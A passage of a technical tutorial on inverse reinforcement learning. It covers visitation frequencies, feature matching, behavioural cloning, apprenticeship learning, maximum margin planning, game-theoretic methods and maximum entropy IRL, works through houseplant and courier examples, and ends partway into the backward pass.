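# Model-based and model-free inverse reinforcement learning by matching visitation frequencies

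## Decision processes, visitation frequencies and the problem of inferring a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from recorded behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer assigns a reward, which is a number, to each state and action, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, we have a record of good behaviour, such as a person's driving, but not the reward. The motive is mostly practical. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that in many domains people can easily demonstrate a task but struggle to design a reward for it.

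Most methods start with a guessed reward, then repeatedly train a learner on it, compare how often the learner and the expert visit each state and take each action, and adjust the reward. Model-based methods use a dynamics model, which gives the probability of each next state after each state and action. Model-free methods rely only on sampled transitions.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process describes an agent that acts step by step. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution $p_0(s)$ over starting states, dynamics $P(s' \mid s, a)$ and a reward $r(s, a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

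Someone looking after a houseplant finds the soil either moist or dry each morning (the state) and chooses whether to water it (the action). Watered soil is moist the next morning. Moist soil left unwatered dries out with probability one half, and dry soil left unwatered stays dry. The soil starts moist. The reward is 1 for each morning the soil is moist, minus 0.5 for the effort of each watering.

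A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the expected total reward it collects. To keep this total finite, we usually either stop after a fixed number of steps, the horizon $H$, or let the process run forever and multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that with $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, and with $\gamma = 1$ all future rewards count equally. In practice people choose a value close to 1. The plant example will use a much lower value, $\gamma = 0.5$, to keep the arithmetic short.

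### Visitation frequencies

The visitation frequency of a state-action pair is the expected number of times that a policy is in that state and takes that action. For a horizon of $H$ steps it is

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a),$$

and in the discounted case it is

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

These are raw counts, so over all pairs they add up to $H$ in the first case and to $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the second. Some papers rescale them to add up to 1. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, keep the raw form, which they call the "occupancy measure", and this avoids extra normalizing factors later. The discounted version is also a count, because if the process ends after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, then $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of visits before it ends.

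Suppose a careful owner waters exactly when the soil is dry. The soil is moist with probability 1, 0.5 and 0.75 on the first three mornings, so the expected number of moist mornings is 2.25 and of dry mornings 0.75. With the discount of 0.5 and an infinite horizon, the expected discounted counts are 1.6 and 0.4.

Not every table of numbers is a possible set of frequencies. An agent can only leave a state as often as it has arrived there, so the discounted frequencies obey a flow equation for every state $s$:

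$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a').$$

The left side counts departures from $s$, and the right side counts arrivals, either because the process starts there or because it moves there. For dry soil under the careful owner, the right side is $0 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1.6 = 0.4$, which equals the left side. With a finite horizon, the same balance holds from one step to the next, without the $\gamma$. Ho and Ermon cite the basic result that these equations, together with the requirement that no frequency is negative, describe exactly the frequencies that some policy can produce. Because the equations are linear in $\rho$, some awkward searches over policies become convex optimisation problems.

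The return is linear too. Each visit to a pair earns that pair's reward, so

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

The dynamics and the policy affect the return only through the visitation frequencies $\rho_\pi$. Two policies with the same frequencies therefore have the same return under every reward, including the expert's unknown one, which is the basic reason for matching frequencies.

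The frequencies also determine the policy. Dividing each action's count by the total for its state gives

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \rho(s,a')},$$

and Ho and Ermon, drawing on earlier work by Syed and colleagues, state that no other policy has those frequencies. (In a state that the policy never reaches, the ratio is zero over zero and the actions can be anything. With a finite horizon, where the policy may change as time runs out, the division has to happen separately at each step.) The table shows three owners, all with $\gamma = 0.5$. The forgetful one waters dry soil only half the time. The contrary one waters moist soil half the time and dry soil never.

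| Owner | Moist, skip | Moist, water | Dry, skip | Dry, water | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Forgetful | 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.375 |
| Contrary | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 |

The careful owner and the contrary owner each find the soil moist 1.6 times and dry 0.4 times, so they differ only in their actions. A method that matched only state visitation frequencies could not tell good plant care from its near opposite.

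### Feature expectations

A plant has four state-action pairs. A robot has far too many to tabulate, and a finite set of recordings will contain almost none of them. Ho and Ermon point out that exact matching would then forbid the learner from entering any pair that happens to be missing from the data. The older remedy is to match a summary. A designer picks a few features $\phi(s,a)$ of each state and action, such as the speed limit of a road or whether it has a stop sign, and computes their expected discounted sum along a trajectory:

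$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

The feature expectations $\mu(\pi)$ are a linear function of the visitation frequencies, and one can estimate the expert's by averaging over the recorded trajectories. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r = w^\top \phi$, then the return is $w^\top \mu(\pi)$. Gammelli and colleagues give the guarantee that when $w$ has length at most 1 and the feature expectations of the expert and learner lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other, their returns differ by at most $\varepsilon$, even if $w$ is unknown.

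The guarantee can fail if the features leave out something the reward depends on. With "the soil is moist" and "the owner waters" as features, the careful owner scores (1.6, 0.4) and the contrary one (1.6, 0.8). Without the second feature, their scores are identical, so if watering lowers the true reward, the learner can match the expert's score exactly and still earn less reward.

### Inferring the reward

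*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) reproduces Stuart Russell's 1998 statement of the inverse problem. The task is to find the reward function that an agent is optimising, given records of its behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, records of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body. The original problem thus included a dynamics model, and model-free methods attempt to solve it without one.

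One reason to infer the reward rather than just copy the behaviour is that a reward can apply in places the expert never went. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly, using recordings of an expert's routes. A preference for fast roads with few stop signs works even at junctions the expert never saw, where a rule like "turn right at this junction" is useless. Another reason is curiosity about the agent itself. According to an overview on the forum LessWrong, one of Russell's motives was that humans and animals have no directly visible reward function, so inferring one from their behaviour might be a way to find it.

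Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, formulated the problem in Markov decision processes and characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. The central difficulty is that this set contains more than one reward. If the reward is zero everywhere, for example, every policy has a return of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. The all-zero reward therefore explains any recording but is useless. In the linear case, it corresponds to $w = 0$, which trivially satisfies the condition that the expert's return be at least as high as that of any other policy.

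Even if we rule out the zero reward, the policy does not determine the reward. If the plant's reward for a moist morning stays at 1, the careful owner's policy is optimal for any watering penalty between 1/4 and 2/3. (Below 1/4 it is better to water moist soil as well, and above 2/3 it is better to let the plant dry out for good.) An observer who knows the whole policy still can't tell whether the penalty is 0.3 or 0.6, and watching the owner for longer would not help.

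Inverse reinforcement learning is ill-posed, meaning that many rewards can explain the expert's behaviour and the problem itself gives no rule for choosing among them. Every practical method therefore adds a rule. Some methods choose the reward under which the expert outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Others use maximum entropy, which favours the most random behaviour consistent with the expert's feature expectations. These rules produce a unique answer, but it may not be the expert's actual reward, and some rewards remain indistinguishable however closely the learner's visitation frequencies match the expert's.

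### Behavioural cloning and compounding error

Anyone who only wants to reproduce the expert's behaviour can skip inferring the reward. Behavioural cloning treats the recordings as a supervised learning problem, with the state as input and the expert's action as the label. It is simple and needs neither a dynamics model nor practice in the environment. Osa and colleagues count the 1988 ALVINN project among its first successes. In that project, a neural network with five hidden units learned to steer a vehicle from camera images.

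The training examples come from states the *expert* visited, but the cloned policy has to act in states that its own actions lead to. A small mistake can take it to a state the recordings do not cover, where a second mistake is more likely. Suppose the clone disagrees with the expert with average probability $\varepsilon$ per step, measured on the expert's states, and each step is worth at most 1. Over $H$ steps, the chance of at least one disagreement is at most $\varepsilon H$, and one disagreement can lose up to $H$ in reward. The loss can therefore reach about $\varepsilon H^2$, so doubling the length of the task quadruples the worst case. Foster and colleagues cite a three-state example in which the loss does grow this way. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) derives the discounted counterpart, with a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ in place of $H^2$.

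Researchers still dispute how much this worst case matters. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid the $H^2$ growth, even if it can query the expert during training. Foster and colleagues then showed that one fairly mild assumption removes much of it. If the expert is deterministic, the same policy is used at every time step, and training minimises the negative log-probability the clone gives to the expert's actions, then the loss grows only linearly in $H$. In their experiments on a simulated walker and an Atari game, with total reward rescaled to be independent of task length, the clone did no worse on longer tasks.

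Imitation seems harder in theory when actions are continuous, as they normally are in robotics. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs control problems in which the error grows exponentially with the horizon even though the dynamics are stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) adds that the guarantees of Foster and colleagues rest on a measure of closeness that is infeasible to achieve in this setting, even for deterministic policies. The simulated walker did fine with continuous actions, so the error evidently doesn't always grow exponentially, but cloning a policy from a fixed set of recordings carries no guarantee against it.

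One solution is to train on the states the learner itself reaches. DAgger, introduced by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), runs the current policy, asks the expert what to do in each state the policy reaches, adds the answers to the training set and repeats. In favourable problems, the number of mistakes then grows linearly with the length of the task. But the expert has to stay available to answer questions.

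Matching visitation frequencies addresses the same weakness without querying the expert again. When a learner drifts into unfamiliar states, its frequencies differ directly from the expert's, however small the individual mistakes that caused the drift. If the absolute differences between expert and learner frequencies add up to $\delta$, and no reward exceeds 1 in size, the returns differ by at most $\delta$, with no further factor for the horizon. Reducing $\delta$ is hard because the learner's frequencies depend on the dynamics as well as on its policy, so the expert's recordings don't contain them. They have to come from a dynamics model or from rollouts, which are trajectories produced by running the learner's policy.

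## The alternating loop and the points where a dynamics model enters

To compare a learner with the expert we need a trained policy, and to train a policy we need a reward. Most methods therefore improve the two in turn. Osa and colleagues reduce a large family of algorithms to one loop. It starts from the expert's recordings, an initial policy and a guessed reward with parameters $w$, and repeats four steps:

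1. Estimate the visitation frequencies of the current policy.
2. Compare them with the frequencies in the expert's recordings, and work out from the difference how an objective depends on $w$.
3. Change $w$ so that the expert looks better relative to the current policy.
4. Improve the policy for the new reward, using any reinforcement learning method.

The third step is the reward update and the fourth is the inner problem. Gammelli and colleagues still teach the same alternation in 2026. Algorithms differ in the objective, in how they solve the inner problem and in where the learner's frequencies come from. For a linear reward $r = w^\top \phi$, the simplest reward update is

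$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\big(\mu_E - \mu(\pi)\big),$$

where $\mu_E$ and $\mu(\pi)$ are the feature expectations of the expert and the learner, and $\eta$ is a step size. If the expert collects more of a feature than the learner does, that feature becomes more valuable, and the next policy will collect more of it.

### An example with two routes

Suppose a courier can reach the depot by route A or route B, and takes A on three of every four trips. We give A the reward $w$ and B the reward 0. Each trip has one choice, so the visitation frequency of A is the share of trips that use it. With a step size of 1, each round we add to $w$ the courier's visitation frequency of A minus the learner's.

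| Round | $w$, exact | Learner's route | Gap | $w$, soft | Learner's share of A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | A | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.50 | A | −0.25 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.25 | A | −0.25 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0 | B | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

In the left half of the table, the learner optimises exactly, taking the route with the higher reward, or B if they tie. It starts on B and falls 0.75 short of the courier's visits to A, so $w$ rises to 0.75. It then takes A on every trip, which is 0.25 too often, and after three such rounds $w$ is back at zero. The sequence B, A, A, A repeats forever. No single policy in the sequence matches the courier's behaviour, but the average of the four takes A three times in four, as the courier does. A smaller step size does not help, because only the sign of $w$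 affects the choice. The underlying problem is that mixing the routes is optimal only when they have equal reward, and then every other choice is optimal too.

In the right half, the learner follows a soft-optimal policy, which maximises expected reward plus a bonus for randomness. With a bonus of standard size, it takes A with probability $e^w/(1+e^w)$, so a small change in $w$ now causes a small change in behaviour. The weight goes 0, 0.25, 0.44, 0.58 and tends to $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, where the probability is exactly 3/4. This time one policy matches the courier, and the reward is not zero. But if the courier takes B every fourth trip to collect the post, 1.10 reflects how often the courier collects the post rather than a mild preference for A.

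### Why a small gap is enough

For a linear reward, the expert's return exceeds the learner's by $w^\top(\mu_E - \mu(\pi))$. The earlier guarantee, that a small gap in feature expectations means a small loss, then follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$\big|w^\top(\mu_E - \mu(\pi))\big| \;\le\; \|w\|_2\,\|\mu_E - \mu(\pi)\|_2 .$$

The two sides are equal when $w$ points in the direction of the gap. So if $w$ can be any vector of length at most 1, the distance between the feature expectations is the loss under the least favourable reward.

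The same idea works for any class $\mathcal{F}$ of rewards. The quantity to shrink is

$$\max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; J(\pi_E, f) - J(\pi, f),$$

where $J(\pi, f)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under reward $f$. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains every reward between −1 and 1, this equals the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of visitation frequencies. A smaller class is easier to satisfy but protects against fewer rewards. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the guarantee fails gradually. If the true reward differs slightly from every linear combination of the features, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest difference in any state.

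### Abbeel and Ng's algorithm

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm solves the inner problem exactly and avoids endless cycling by keeping every policy it has found. In each round, it looks for the reward under which the expert beats all of them by the widest margin:

$$t = \max_{\|w\|_2 \le 1}\; \min_{j}\; w^\top\big(\mu_E - \mu(\pi_j)\big).$$

The algorithm then computes the optimal policy for that reward, adds it to the collection and repeats until $t$ falls to a tolerance $\varepsilon$. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are its feature expectations, $w$ is perpendicular to the plane that best separates the expert's point from the others. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, solves the same problem. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the reward as a classifier that can distinguish the expert from every strategy found so far.

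The reward has to separate the courier from every strategy in the collection because comparing against only the latest policy can make the algorithm cycle. If the reward $w$ for route A had to separate the courier only from the latest policy, the best choice would be $w = 1$ after a learner that takes B and $w = -1$ after a learner that takes A. The learner would then alternate between the routes forever, taking route A half the time on average instead of the courier's three quarters. With both policies in the collection, no reward puts the courier ahead of both, so $t$ is zero and the algorithm stops.

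At that point, for any reward in the class, at least one policy in the collection performs within $\varepsilon$ of the expert, but which one depends on the unknown reward. Abbeel and Ng give two ways to handle this. A designer can inspect the policies and pick one, and with $k$ features never needs to inspect more than $k+1$. Alternatively, the algorithm can find the weighted average of the policies' feature expectations closest to the expert's and use the weights as probabilities. The resulting mixed policy draws one policy at the start of each trajectory and follows it to the end. For the courier, it takes A with probability 3/4.

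The final reward in this example is $w = 0$, which does not explain the expert's behavior. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm need not recover the expert's reward, and that its guarantee depends only on matching feature expectations.

They also give a variant that needs less computation, the projection method, which replaces the search for the widest margin with a geometric projection. It keeps a single point $\bar\mu$, which starts at the first policy's feature expectations. After each new policy, it draws a line from $\bar\mu$ through that policy's feature expectations and moves $\bar\mu$ to the point on the line nearest the expert's feature expectations, $\mu_E$. The next reward has weights $w = \mu_E - \bar\mu$, the vector from the current point to the expert's. Because $\bar\mu$ is always a weighted average of the feature expectations of policies already found, some mixture of those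 policies can reproduce it.

Both versions stop after at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)$$

rounds, if each feature lies between 0 and 1. The proof shows that as long as the distance to the expert exceeds $\varepsilon$, each round multiplies it by at most $\sqrt{k/(k+(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)}$. This factor is only just below 1, so the bound is very loose. With 64 features and a tolerance of 0.01, measured after rescaling the visits to add up to 1, it allows about 8.6 million rounds. In their driving experiments, Abbeel and Ng ran 30.

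Their other experiment used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions, a few of which carried a reward. Each move failed 30% of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. The projection method converged slightly faster than the margin method. The algorithm came close to the expert's performance with a few recorded trajectories, far fewer than several methods that copied actions directly needed. That comparison favours the algorithm somewhat, because its exact solver used the true dynamics, while the copying methods had only the recordings. Abbeel and Ng studied how many demonstrations the algorithm needs and took the dynamics as given.

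A demonstrator drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including "nice", which avoids collisions, and "nasty", which seeks them. A person chose among the learned policies by inspection, and those chosen recognisably reproduced every style. The frequencies sometimes matched only loosely. In the nasty style, for example, the demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learner 32%. The learned reward weights mostly made sense, with collisions weighted −0.08 for the nice style and +0.23 for the nasty one.

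### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, also look for a reward that separates the expert from the alternatives, but demand a wider margin over behaviour that differs more from the expert's. They write the method with costs. In terms of reward, it minimises

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\max_{\rho}\big(w^\top F_i\,\rho + \ell_i^\top \rho\big) - w^\top F_i\,\rho_i\Big].$$

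Here $\rho_i$ holds the expert's visits in the $i$-th example, and $F_i$ lists the features of each state and action there. The vector $\ell_i$ assigns a bonus to departures from the expert's behaviour, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the method penalizes large weights. Each example can have its own map, so one set of weights can apply to many maps.

The maximum over $\rho$ is an ordinary planning problem whose reward is the current estimate plus the bonus. If $\rho_i^*$ contains the visitation frequencies of the best plan, the update for $w$ includes the familiar difference $F_i(\rho_i - \rho_i^*)$ between the expert's feature counts and the planner's. The bonus rewards the planner for leaving the expert's route, so $w$ has to favor that route strongly enough to outweigh the bonus.

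Ratliff and colleagues applied the method to route planning for outdoor robots. They could solve the inner problem with fast existing tools, such as dynamic programming and A*, a shortest-path search algorithm. Those planners return a single best route, but Osa and colleagues point out that robots with many joints often need randomised policies and approximate planning.

The courier example shows how this objective differs from matching. Three examples take A, one takes B, and the bonus for the wrong route is 1. If $\lambda$ is small, the objective is lowest at $w = 1$, and the learner takes A on every trip. Maximum margin planning treats the trip by B as a mistake and returns a clear preference for A, whereas Abbeel and Ng's margin step ended at zero. Gammelli and colleagues point out more generally that an imperfect expert may not be optimal under any informative reward, in which case Abbeel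 and Ng's optimisation can collapse to $w = 0$. Maximum margin planning tolerates some violations of the margin and still returns a usable reward. However, if the courier had a reason for sometimes taking B, the learned behaviour does not reflect it.

### The zero-sum game

Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) recasts the problem as a zero-sum game between two players. One chooses a policy to maximize its performance relative to the expert's, and the other chooses a reward to minimize that relative performance.

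Their version assumes that the designer knows the sign of every feature, so that more of each feature is never worse. The reward weights are then non-negative, and Syed and Schapire scale them to add up to 1. The value of the game is

$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\,\min_{w}\; w^\top\big(\mu(\psi) - \mu_E\big),$$

where $\psi$ ranges over mixed policies. It cannot be negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value stays the same if the reward player moves first, and once the reward is fixed, some policy does at least as well as the expert.

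The game's value can be positive, and the learner then beats the expert under every permitted reward. For example, if we specify that route A is good, the algorithm takes A on every trip and exceeds the courier's count by 0.25. If we are unsure whether A is good or bad, we can enter its feature twice, once with each sign. The game's value is then zero, and the learner goes back to matching the courier's count.

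Syed and Schapire solve the game with multiplicative weights. Every feature starts with the same weight. In each round, the algorithm computes an optimal policy for the current weights, then shrinks each feature's weight, most for the features on which the learner is furthest ahead of the expert, so the weights concentrate on the features where the learner is behind. After the last round, it returns a mixture of all the policies with equal probabilities. The number of rounds in the guarantee grows with $\ln k$, where $k$ is the number of features, compared with $k \ln k$ for Abbeel and Ng.

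In a driving simulator, Syed and Schapire used a deliberately bad expert, who drove slowly, hit other cars 2.23 times per second and left the road 8 times per second. The projection method reproduced both rates exactly. Their own algorithm drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road, but it achieved the same results without an expert. In this case the improvement came from the designer's knowledge that speed is good and collisions are bad, and the demonstrations had no visible effect.

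### Why the average of the policies works

In the courier example, each round adds the current gap to $w$, so after $T$ rounds the average gap is the total change in $w$ divided by $T$. Since $w$ stays between 0 and 0.75, the average gap has magnitude at most $0.75/T$, even though each round's gap has magnitude at least 0.25.

The general version uses the idea of regret. Write $g_t(f) = J(\pi_E, f) - J(\pi_t, f)$ for the expert's lead over the policy of round $t$ under reward $f$. The regret of the sequence of rewards $f_1, \dots, f_T$ is how much larger the total lead would have been under the best single reward, chosen with hindsight:

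$$R_T = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t(f) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t(f_t).$$

A method is "no-regret" if $R_T/T$ tends to zero. Gradient steps have this property here, because $g_t$ is linear in the reward, and so do multiplicative weights. Let $r$ be the true reward, which we assume lies in $\mathcal{F}$. The expert's lead over an equal mixture of the policies is the average of its leads over each of them, and

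$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t(r) \;\le\; \frac{R_T}{T} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t(f_t) \;\le\; \frac{R_T}{T}.$$

The first inequality is the definition of regret. The second holds because $\pi_t$ is optimal for $f_t$, so the expert cannot achieve a higher return under that reward. Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general form, in which the policies only have to do at least as well as the expert on average. The argument does not require the rewards $f_t$ to converge, or any single policy to be good under every reward.

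A mixture is awkward to deploy. Suppose a car's only feature is its sideways position on the road, and the expert stays in the middle. A mixture that drives along the left edge on half its trips and the right edge on the other half has the right average position, but no trip looks like the expert's. Syed and Schapire note that at least one policy in the mixture must meet the guarantee by itself, since an average cannot exceed all of its members, but we would need the true reward to know which one.

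Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, instead return the single policy with the lowest validation error. They also distinguish two ways to play the game. In "dual" methods, the reward changes by no-regret steps and the policy responds optimally each time. In "primal" methods, the policy changes by no-regret steps, for example by training on the average of all past rewards, and each new reward is the one that most separates the expert from the current policy. They count most algorithms as dual. They list Syed and Schapire's algorithm as primal, but its 2007 pseudocode uses multiplicative weights to update the reward, which fits their definition of dual. At least one side has to change gradually, because if both respond only to the other's latest move, they cycle like the courier alternating between A and B.

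### Three uses of a dynamics model

Given the two sets of feature expectations, the reward update only subtracts one from the other, so it doesn't need a dynamics model. A model can help to obtain the learner's visitation frequencies, solve the inner problem, or carry gradients from later states back to earlier actions. An algorithm may use a model for just one of these.

**Computing visits.** If we know the transition probabilities, the flow equations give the policy's visitation frequencies exactly. Syed and Schapire obtain feature expectations by solving one system of linear equations per feature, or approximately by iteration. Without a model, we run the policy and average over rollouts. Abbeel and Ng use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average, to bound the number of demonstrations they need, and the same inequality applies to the learner's rollouts. Guaranteeing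 an error below 0.01 in one rescaled feature, with 95% confidence, takes about 18,400 rollouts for each round's new policy. This is a worst-case figure, and real algorithms work with noisier estimates. More rollouts reduce sampling error, but more computation doesn't correct the errors a wrong model introduces.

**Solving the inner problem.** With a model, a planner can compare actions without taking them in the real environment. Maximum margin planning depends on this, and Swamy and colleagues note that specialised planners can solve the inner problem with little computation in some cases. Without a model, the learner has to discover good behaviour by trial. When the dynamics are unknown, Syed and Schapire sketch how to fit a model to the expert's own trajectories. They trust it only for states and actions the expert visited often, and send every other transition to a "dead state" so that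 the planner gains nothing by going there. The number of trajectories in their guarantee grows with the cube of the number of states, which means trillions for a grid the size of Abbeel and Ng's.

**Passing gradients through transitions.** Suppose a model gives the next state as a smooth function $s' = f(s,a)$. The chain rule then shows how a small change in the action changes the reward in the next state:

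$$\frac{\partial r(s')}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial r}{\partial s'}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}.$$

Repeating the step gives the effect on later rewards. A model-free method has no $\partial f/\partial a$ and must estimate from many trials which actions tend to precede high reward. Differentiating through the model requires accurate derivatives as well as accurate predictions, and errors in the derivatives multiply over many steps. Osa and colleagues describe how Baram and colleagues added a forward model to generative adversarial imitation learning, Ho and Ermon's method in which a classifier supplies the reward. The version with the model did better than the original in continuous control tasks.

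### How the labels blur

Osa and colleagues call a method model-based if it assumes known dynamics. This definition does not clearly classify methods that learn a model as they run. For example, they discuss guided cost learning in the model-based part of the chapter but list it as model-free in the survey's table of methods. Its reward update uses sampled trajectories and needs only a simulator to produce them, but its policy optimiser fits simple local dynamics to those samples and uses them to compute better controls. In the terms used here, its estimate of the visits is model-free, while its solution to the inner problem is model-based.

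| Method | Learner's visits | Inner problem | Label in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng, driving experiment | Rollouts | Solver on a discretised version of the task | Model-based |
| Maximum margin planning | The planned route | Planner with known dynamics | Model-based |
| Guided cost learning | Rollouts | Local dynamics fitted to rollouts | Both |
| Generative adversarial imitation learning | Rollouts | Policy updates from rollouts | Model-free |

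Abbeel and Ng's method, the oldest in the table, is a hybrid. Its pseudocode lets the user either compute the feature expectations or estimate them by sampling, and use any reinforcement learning algorithm for the inner problem. With sampling and a model-free solver, the method runs without a model. More recently, Ren and colleagues gave model-free and model-based variants of one method. The variants search for a policy differently in the inner problem but update the reward in the same way.

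The survey also lists the advantages and disadvantages of each family as of 2018. Model-free methods work with nonlinear and unknown dynamics but must sample many trajectories. Model-based methods use data efficiently, but learning the model can be very hard, and the methods are difficult to apply to underactuated systems, which have fewer motors than ways to move. The survey names only two model-free methods with nonlinear rewards, including guided cost learning, and describes such methods as not well investigated.

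The same survey includes a partial counterexample to its entry on underactuated systems. Englert and colleagues used a learned dynamics model to teach an underactuated robot arm to hit a ball, although their method reproduced demonstrated trajectories and did not infer a reward.

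## Maximum entropy with known dynamics: computing visits by dynamic programming

Many policies, and many mixtures of policies, can match an expert's feature expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that earlier methods gave no rule for choosing among them. They proposed choosing the matching distribution over trajectories with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one. This produces a single policy instead of a mixture and tolerates mistakes in the recordings. When the dynamics are known, it also lets us compute the learner's visits without rollouts.

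### From matched features to trajectory probabilities

Suppose first that transitions are deterministic, as on a road map. The starting state and the actions then determine the whole trajectory $\tau$. Write $\phi(\tau)$ for the sum of the features along it. We want probabilities $P(\tau)$ that maximise the entropy

$$-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\tau P(\tau)\,\phi(\tau)=\mu_E,\quad \sum_\tau P(\tau)=1.$$

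Any other distribution that fits the constraints would favour some trajectories without support from the features. Gleave and Toyer (2022) mention a second justification in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If an adversary can choose the true distribution from all those that fit the data, predicting with the maximum entropy distribution minimises the worst-case expected log loss, where log loss is the negative log-probability assigned to the outcome.

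To solve the problem, we attach a Lagrange multiplier to each constraint, $w$ for the features and $\nu$ for the total probability. Setting the derivative with respect to $P(\tau)$ to zero gives

$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 + w^\top\phi(\tau) + \nu = 0,$$

and therefore

$$P(\tau)=\frac{e^{w^\top\phi(\tau)}}{Z(w)},\qquad Z(w)=\sum_\tau e^{w^\top\phi(\tau)}.$$

The multipliers are reward weights, since $w^\top\phi(\tau)$ is the total reward of the trajectory. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely. The normalising constant $Z(w)$, called the partition function, sums over every possible trajectory, which makes the method hard to run without a model.

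We choose $w$ to make the recordings as likely as possible. Their average log-probability is $L(w)=w^\top\mu_E-\log Z(w)$, and the derivative of the second term is an average over the learner's own trajectories:

$$\nabla\log Z(w)=\frac{1}{Z(w)}\sum_\tau \phi(\tau)\,e^{w^\top\phi(\tau)}=\sum_\tau P(\tau)\,\phi(\tau).$$

So the gradient is

$$\nabla L(w)=\mu_E-\mu(\pi_w)=\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_E(s,a)-\rho_w(s,a)\big)\,\phi(s,a),$$

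where $\rho_E$ and $\rho_w$ are the visitation frequencies of the expert and the learner. This is the simple reward update from before, now with a likelihood behind it, and the soft learner in the two-route example was following it. Differentiating once more gives minus the covariance matrix of $\phi(\tau)$, so $L$ is concave and gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a poor local optimum. At the maximum, the feature expectations match.

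The maximum may lie at infinity. If a courier takes route A on every trip, matching those visits requires giving route A a probability of exactly 1. No finite weights do this, so $w$ keeps growing. Practical versions therefore penalise large weights. Ziebart and colleagues use an update rule that roughly amounts to penalising the sum of the weights' absolute values. Such a penalty also allows for sampling error in $\mu_E$.

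### Competition between whole routes

Some earlier probabilistic methods compared the actions available in each state, making an action's probability proportional to the exponential of the best return still available after it. Ziebart and colleagues contrast this with the maximum entropy model using three equally good routes between two places. The first fork separates route 3 from a road that later splits into routes 1 and 2. In the action-based model, half the drivers take route 3 and a quarter take each of the others, whereas the maximum entropy model gives each route a third. In larger networks, comparing actions one at a time can make the route with the highest reward less likely than a worse one.

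Counting routes has its own drawback, because the learned reward then depends partly on how the designer divides the world into states and actions. If the designer redraws the map to show route 3 as two parallel lanes, it becomes two of four equal routes, and its share rises from a third to a half although nothing has changed for the drivers.

### The backward and forward passes

With three choices at each step, there are about $5\times10^{47}$ trajectories of 100 steps, too many to list when computing $Z$. Dynamic programming avoids listing them by reusing computations for trajectories that pass through the same state.

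The backward pass computes the policy. Let $Z_t(s)$ be the sum of $e^{\text{return}}$ over all ways of continuing from state $s$ at step $t$. We start at the end with $Z_H(s)=1$ and work towards the beginning:

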